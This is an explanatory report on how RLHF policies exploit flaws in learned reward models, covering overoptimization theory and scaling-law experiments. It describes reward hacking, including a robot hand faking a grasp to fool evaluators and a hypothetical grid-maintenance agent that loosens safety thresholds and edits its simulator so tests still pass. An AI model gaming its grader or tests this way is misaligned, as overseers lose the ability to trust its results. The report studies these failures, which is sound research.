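# How hard reinforcement learning searches for flaws in learned reward models

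## How a model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. The reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, so it scores some kinds of output, called exploits, higher than their quality deserves. Researchers disagree about how reliably training finds exploits and how much damage the ones it finds will do. Both depend on how training works, particularly which outputs are scored and how far the language model can move from where it started.

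Before this stage, the language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons why developers do not simply collect more demonstrations: good ones are expensive to write, and qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct answer for an annotator to write. Annotators find it much easier to pick the better of two answers.

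The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reference policy is that model before reinforcement learning, and researchers measure how far the policy moves away from it during training.

### From comparisons to a score

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a public course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The resulting record contains the prompt, both answers and the choice, but no score for either answer.

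To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's share of their combined strength. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, and the strengths are e^a and e^b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

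Suppose the reward model gives the scattering answer 1.5 and the vague answer −0.5. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 percent, that the scattering answer is preferred. A difference of 1 would give about 73 percent, and a difference of 0 would give 50 percent. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, and a score of 1.5 has meaning only relative to other scores.

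Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the choices annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. The logistic loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had picked the vague answer instead, the loss would be 2.13, and the update would push the two scores towards each other. Developers usually make the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Lambert notes that they tend to train it on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

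The loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset. The reward model will still score an answer unlike anything in those pairs, but that score has not been checked against any comparison. The Bradley–Terry assumption is also only an approximation. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators are noisy and differ from one another, yet the reward model has to combine their judgments into a single score for each answer.

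### One step of policy optimization

Policy optimization changes the policy so that its outputs score higher. The common algorithms are all based on the policy gradient. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, derives this gradient in full. One step goes as follows.

The policy writes several answers to a prompt, say four. The reward model scores them 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, and subtracting it gives each answer an advantage: −0.3, +0.4, −0.1 and 0. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights by an amount proportional to

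advantage × gradient of log π(answer | prompt),

where π is the probability under the policy. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the answer that scored exactly the average has no effect. Then the updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats over thousands or even millions of batches.

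The algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the average. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict the expected score, and it clips updates that would change an output's probability too much at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) omits that network and compares each answer with the others in its group, much as in the example. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the reward from that group.

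Training scores only outputs that the policy itself produces, and this detail of the procedure matters most for how training finds flaws. The reward model may give an absurdly high score to some text, but if the policy never writes that text, the score never enters an update. Whether training finds an exploit therefore depends on the policy's propensity for it, meaning the probability that the current policy produces that kind of output without being asked to. If the propensity is one in a billion and stays there, a training run that samples ten million answers has about a 99 percent chance of never producing the exploit.

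The same weights produce every output, so raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of similar ones. If slightly longer answers keep scoring above average, even longer ones become more common and appear in later batches, where they can be reinforced in turn. Training can therefore reach outputs that the reference policy would almost never have written, provided the intermediate outputs also score above average. A worst-case search would find the reward model's largest errors, however unlikely the outputs that trigger them. A single policy-gradient step clearly does not do this, but it is much less clear what a great many steps do.

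### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Researchers measure how far the policy has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL = the average, over outputs y drawn from the policy, of log(π(y) / ρ(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of y under the policy and ρ(y) its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy gave a certain answer half the time and the policy now gives it every time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave that answer one time in a thousand, it is about 6.9 nats.

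The measure is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's own outputs. It grows large when the policy favours outputs that the reference policy would hardly ever give, but grows much less when the policy stops giving some of the answers it used to. As Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of the same course, it is also easy to estimate by sampling text from the policy, computing the text's log-probability under both models, and subtracting.

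The KL penalty puts this quantity into the training objective. Instead of the expected score alone, the policy maximizes

expected score − β × KL,

where the developer chooses the coefficient β. An answer that was improbable under the reference policy now needs a higher score to be worth producing. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula, the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the score.

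In *Lecture 3*, Lambert considers the KL penalty critical when a reward model supplies the score, but says that developers often shrink or drop it when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Recent recipes for models that carry out long tasks with software tools also shrink or drop it. Lambert says the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use no KL penalty.

### Best-of-n

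Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to raise the score, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it as a baseline because they can derive its effect on the output distribution analytically.

Rank every possible answer to a prompt by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n outputs gives the divergence from the reference policy:

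KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 6 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives these values. It is the OpenAI study that first carefully measured what happens to quality as a learned score goes up.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers use it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. At most, best-of-n can always pick the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the n draws are unlikely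 to contain the same answer twice, which should usually be true for longer answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

The density n × u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. An exploit that the policy produces once in a billion samples has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected at n = 1,000. Policy optimization has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. It also tends to need many more nats of KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much the two methods optimize.

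### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. The gold reward is the measure that researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. Ideally that would be human judgement, but tracing how quality changes over a training run would require people to judge a very large number of outputs, which is expensive.

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labeling by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score throughout. In their runs, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, and *Revisiting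 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

With this substitution, an experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite an earlier case in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the human evaluators approved. A gold reward model built from such approvals would have counted this behavior as a success.

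### Learned and hand-written graders

A grader is anything that scores outputs during training. Besides reward models, developers use language models as judges. They prompt a general-purpose model with instructions for rating an answer or choosing between two, then convert the result into a reward. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on benchmarks for the task, but they are cheaper to set up and widely used.

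Programmers can also write the reward by hand, and a well-known exploit comes from such a reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

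The fault in that case was in a rule that anyone could have read. Reward models and language-model judges are neural networks that learn from examples, and nobody can list the faults in what they have learned by inspecting them. From here on, this report covers those two kinds of grader.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on monetary policy, that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

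- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Picking basketball players by height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), yields some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may have been better throughout the comparison data and stop being better beyond a certain length.
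- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not move the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own, knowing which proxy is in use, acts so as to break the link between proxy and goal.

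## The argument that every learned reward will be broken

Some AI safety researchers argue that a policy optimized hard enough against a learned reward will eventually exploit it, with serious consequences. This claim is much stronger than Goodhart's law, which describes a tendency, and the argument for it needs five premises.

1. Every learned reward has errors.
2. Optimization finds the errors.
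3. The errors it finds come to outweigh real quality.
4. The result is seriously bad and not merely odd.
5. Repair cannot keep pace.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. An error may lie in text that training never produces, or may do nothing worse than make an answer long-winded. Some of the claims are also better supported than others. Researchers have proved that errors exist in nearly every case, but the claim about repair is mostly a forecast.

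### Every learned reward has errors

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) formalizes this premise. It calls a proxy reward hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

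The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth one point. If the designer rewards it only for the attic, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, even though this proxy leaves out the kitchen. But the same proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then earns half a point of proxy reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns none despite being worth twice as much.

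Language models choose their outputs by random sampling. Skalse and colleagues prove that when such random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. If these frequencies are treated as coordinates, expected reward is a linear function of them, so it rises steadily in one direction. When the proxy and the true reward rise in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such changes exist even among policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum.

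With a finite list of policies there may be no such room, and Skalse and colleagues show that there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rederives their main theorem from a more general one and adds a small missing condition to this exception. The exception guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but there is no reason to think that fitting a network to human comparisons would produce it.

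So the premise holds, but it establishes little, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to produce either policy. The definition even covers behavior with low proxy reward and high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

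### Optimization finds the errors

The simplest reason to expect that every learned reward will be broken comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, it will on average be worth less than they estimated. This happens even when the estimates are unbiased and nobody is looking for errors to exploit. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will overestimate the project's value by that much on average. With thirty such projects the figure is about 2.0, and with a thousand about 3.2.

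The curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's correction of their own figures (2007), when the true values of the three projects lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the best project is chosen 73 percent of the time. At three units apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best project is chosen 98 percent of the time. Disappointment also doesn't always mean a loss, since someone choosing among three worthless projects is no worse off for picking the most overrated one. Smith and Winkler also propose using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before anyone acts on them.

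Past attacks on machine learning systems give a more direct reason for concern. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that, to its knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had trained an adversary that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Reward models are unlikely to be more resistant to attack.

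FAR.AI then rated several ways of training or checking an AI system with the help of a second model, based on how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive to do so would be. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, it rated the ability medium and both the incentive and the overall risk high. For imitation learning, it also rated the ability medium, but the incentive low and the overall risk low to medium. It gave the same overall rating to tools that audit a model without training it. FAR.AI states that these ratings are subjective, but the contrast with imitation learning shows the reasoning behind them. The incentive is higher in reinforcement learning because training increases the helper's score.

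However, an incentive to exploit flaws does not ensure that training will search for them. FAR.AI's researchers built their Go adversary solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary training, FAR.AI allows, the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that underlies policy optimization). That process learns only from the policy's own outputs, so whether it finds what a determined attacker would find is an empirical question that a risk rating cannot settle.

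### Agents that seek high grades

The search would be less crude if the policy itself were looking for the grader's mistakes. In a parable from the alignment literature, a mother has a son who has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (a "value-child") or about her evaluation of how hard he works and how well he behaves (an "evaluation-child"). At first nobody could tell the two apart. But as evaluation-child grows cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgement. Say she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates any plan that keeps her son near the gym a little higher. He then spends more time there and less on his homework. If he became clever enough, he would look for whatever got the highest possible rating from her, even if it had nothing to do with school. Value-child has no reason to look for her mistakes, because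 he isn't trying to get a high rating.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that proposes plans to get high grades. It always has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader, and the more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one. Proponents of this argument conclude that developers should not build systems with that incentive.

They explicitly do not object to using a grader in training. Reward can shape a network's weights without becoming the network's goal. A policy trained on a grader's scores may turn out like either child, so the parable supports the premise only for policies that pursue the grade itself.

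Critics have also objected that value-child is no easier to produce. If the mother praises her son when he only looks busy, he may come to value looking busy, and will then put all his ingenuity into it. They add that a flawed grader is good enough if it can withstand the plans that the system it grades could actually come up with.

### The errors come to outweigh real quality

Finding an error in the reward model does not by itself make outputs worse. An answer can get undeserved reward for its length and still be better than the one it replaced. The premise holds only if the errors grow until they cancel the real gains.

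Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a proxy can agree closely with true value and still lead to the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which allow four states. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a collision. A proxy that copies the first three values exactly but gives the collision 1.0 is wrong about only one state, yet an agent that optimizes it fully will crash the trains. With a million states, a proxy could be right about all but one and still lead to the worst outcome. If people regard no state as perfect, only a proxy that matches their values in every state is sure to be safe.

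*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the error arises more naturally. The agent must pass through an intermediate state that carries a penalty to reach a prize. In specifying the reward, the designer slightly confuses the value of getting to that state with a reward for being there. Once the confusion passes a certain threshold, the best policy under the faulty reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, incurring the penalty at every step and never collecting the prize.

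Both results show that a proxy can be disastrous even when its error is small. Neither gives the probability that a reward model fitted to human comparisons would be disastrous in this way, and both assume that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum. The error does no harm if the optimizer never reaches the one misvalued state in a million.

Training an agent on a faulty reward does not always lower the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents trained on nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments. True reward dropped in five of the nine cases. However, these proxies were written by hand rather than learned.

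What counts as a drop also matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy it started from. This standard is much more forgiving than the one Skalse and colleagues use, and more practical, because a developer can always go back to the reference policy. A trained policy that pads its answers but still improves on the reference policy would not count as reward hacking.

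### The result is seriously bad

The boat that circled a lagoon frustrated its designers but endangered nobody. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are similarly benign, but argue that they are harmless because the systems have limited ability. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A system has to be competent to do much worse than that. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of such an untrained system and that of a highly capable agent maximizing an arbitrary reward.

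Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much a proxy reward must convey about the designer's true preferences if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The probability of yes is the safety threshold in the first and roughly the value the agent would achieve with an arbitrary reward in the second. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A human choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need millions of them.

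That is a lot of data but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent would need a list of perhaps millions or billions of such outcomes in case the first ones prove unattainable. Whether the data requirement is prohibitive therefore depends almost entirely on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as an input. The bound also counts information from every source, including whatever a language model learned about human preferences from text before it was made into a reward model.

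The other assumptions are also strong. The agent knows its environment and picks the exact policy that maximizes the proxy. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although a second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes. Language models trained for a limited time under a KL penalty do not maximize the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any amount of information, some proxy makes an agent useful if the agent optimizes it weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They leave open whether the danger extends to models whose weights developers freeze before deployment, as they do for most language models.

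Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how the same kind of flaw becomes more dangerous as a system gains control over more important things. The premise is much weaker for a chatbot that only writes answers.

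### Repair cannot keep pace

Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. FAR.AI worries that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to fool the people too. In 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would make AI systems robust against catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would do so afterward, and a 35 percent chance that they never would.

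Marklund and colleagues offer a more principled reason for doubt. They write that a designer can patch any particular failure after noticing it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. This is surely right, but repair during training only has to deal with the failures that training finds. The case against repair is therefore only as strong as the case that training searches widely. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest continually updating the reward as a possible solution.

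One theoretical result is hopeful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired by its method does at least as well on true reward as the reference policy, though it may do no better.

### Prediction and precaution

People who say that training works like a worst-case attacker may be predicting that training will find a reward model's flaws, or they may be recommending that developers design as if it would, the way an engineer designs a bridge for a load it will probably never carry. Evidence that training misses most flaws would refute the prediction, but the recommendation would still be sound, at least where a single failure would be very harmful.

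Skalse and colleagues mostly do the latter. They make no assumption about how optimization moves through the space of policies, and they defend this as reasonable caution because researchers understand deep reinforcement learning poorly. They advise treating a learned reward as a means of producing a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

Making a model more robust can reduce its performance, though. FAR.AI cites an image classifier with one of the best certified defences of 2022, which reached 84 percent accuracy on ordinary images, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. How much performance developers should give up for robustness depends on how likely training is to find the flaws, so the recommendation still relies partly on the prediction.

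### Three tests for worst-case search

The prediction is too vague to check as it stands. It combines three claims about training, which evidence can support or refute separately.

Reach is the ability to find high-scoring outputs that the policy almost never produces. Researchers can test it by attacking the reward model to find text that it scores far too highly, measuring how likely the reference policy is to produce that text, and checking whether the policy ever learns to produce it during training. The claim fails if training finds only exploits that the policy already produced occasionally, or could approach through a series of steps that each raised the score.

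Preference is a tendency to favour errors over real quality. Suppose answer A has a quality of 8 and the reward model overrates it by 1, while answer B has a quality of 2 and the reward model overrates it by 5. Their scores are 9 and 7. A search for the largest error would return B, but training favours A because it responds only to the total score. If a third answer, C, has a quality of 2 and is overrated by 9, its score is 11 and training favours it instead. The outcome depends on how large the errors are relative to real differences in quality among the policy's outputs. Researchers can test for preference by measuring how much of a rise in proxy reward also appears in gold reward. The claim holds if training keeps choosing errors where real improvements were available.

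A policy has aim if it uses a model of the grader to choose its answers. Without aim, a policy can still drift into flattery because flattering answers scored well, even if it represents nothing about the grader. To detect aim, researchers can tell the policy that a different grader will score its answer, keep the task the same, and check whether the answer changes to suit that grader. A policy with aim could have much greater reach, because it could work out from what it knows about the grader that some unusual output would score well and produce it on the first attempt, without earlier rewards leading it there.

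## How true quality changes as the score is pushed up

To test whether training exploits the reward model's errors rather than improving real quality, researchers can track gold reward as proxy reward rises. In experiments since 2020, gold reward has usually risen for a while and then fallen.

### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. The answer with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. They raised the proxy reward with best-of-n or PPO, and mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty. In their setup, the penalty affected gold reward much as stopping early would. Gold scores are scaled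 so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

They plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, and found that two short formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the rate at which gold reward grows early on, and β is the rate at which that growth wears off. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

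### Where gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, gold reward is αd − βd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of gold reward with respect to d is α − β − β log d, so gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero when log d = α/β. Because the logarithms differ by 1, d is e times as large at this point as at the peak (about 2.7 times), and the KL divergence is e² times as large (about 7.4 times).

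Neither ratio depends on α or β. Every proxy that obeys these laws therefore has the same curve apart from its height and width:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| one half | 91% | 95% |
| at the peak | 100% | 100% |
| twice | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

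The peak in true quality is broad. A developer who goes to twice the KL divergence at the peak loses 17 percent of the gain with best-of-n and 8 percent with reinforcement learning.

In practice, best-of-n rarely goes far past the point where gold reward peaks. Suppose the peak is at n = 1,000, where the divergence is about 5.9 nats. The whole gain would be lost at four times that divergence, 23.6 nats, which would take about 50 billion samples for every prompt. With a much worse proxy that peaks at n = 10, the whole gain would be lost by about n = 740.

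Reinforcement learning reaches the point where gold reward falls back to its starting level far more easily. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If gold reward peaks at step 200, the law predicts that it will return to its starting level around step 540.

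### How well the laws predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula extrapolated well, which is good evidence for it because they could not have fitted it to those later results. They also extended the reinforcement learning formula from low divergences to higher ones, but that was not an advance prediction in the same sense. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, even though its curve looks close to a straight line in d.

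The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n for the same gold reward. It then reaches a higher peak in gold reward before errors in the proxy cause a decline. This would surprise someone who thinks of optimization as an attack on the proxy and so expects the more powerful method to do worse.

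### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, and only β fell as they grew. Small changes in β have large effects because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α is three times β, cutting β by a tenth almost doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak gold reward by about a quarter.

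More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and optimizing against them gained little. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues expected larger proxies to reach the threshold with fewer comparisons, but they did not, although this contradicted some of the team's other internal results.

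*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines the effect of the amount of training data, which the original study could not describe cleanly. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies come from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold reward they reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that fit, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises it as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

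The fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold near 2,000 may be specific to the older models or to how Gao and colleagues collected their data. Adding enough noise to flip a third of the labels left the trend intact, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about equally well. The experiment either picked the best of the sampled answers or reweighted them to approximate the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it did not train a policy.

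### The same test with human judges

In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used PPO to optimize policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked human labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

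Under light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better. As optimization increased further, their approval fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

A policy at a KL divergence of 250 writes summaries that repeat the same misspellings and stock phrases from post to post. For a post complaining that a landlord has not repaired a broken fridge for a month, its summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends, after some swearing, with a plea for help. The policy had exploited the reward model but kept some of the task: Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still give the rough gist of each post.

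The policies the team put forward stopped well short of this. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Even moderate training of the policy made the reward model less reliable, though perhaps not because the policy was exploiting its flaws. The largest reward model agreed with labelers 70 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, but 62 percent of the time on pairs from a policy of the same size trained with human feedback. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 71 to 60 percent, so the optimized summaries may have been harder to rank.

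The same study used best-of-n, up to n = 2,048, to compare learned reward models with ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when optimizing for ROUGE than when optimizing for any of the learned reward models. Even a learned reward model with many flaws may therefore withstand more optimization than a hand-written formula like ROUGE.

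### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, and solves it for the reward. Any policy therefore implies a reward equal to β × log(π/ρ), where β is the penalty coefficient, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until its implied reward fits the annotators' choices.

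Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, quality often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined.

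The law for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data do not favor either law. *RePO* (2025) applied the reinforcement learning law to another such method, replacing d with the average margin between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers.

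In these experiments, training never samples from the policy and no grader scores its outputs, so the fall in quality cannot come from a search for outputs that score too highly. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the comparison data, which many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, even if almost all the probability has gone to C, which nobody has judged. A rise and fall in quality therefore does not by itself prove that training has searched a grader for flaws.

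### Replications with current models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an open reproduction, reports similar curves with small open models for both PPO and best-of-n. The researchers had to add 25 percent noise to the labels to make overoptimization visible under best-of-n, because it was difficult to observe with clean labels and the number of samples they could feasibly draw.

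The clearest recent case is *Rubric Dropout*, in which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer passed. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs twenty times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it was too expensive to grade every training answer.

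On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined slightly, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on the science benchmark, dropping 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift that judge's whole curve without making either curve bend down. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also looked at the answers, which had become less varied and more like templates.

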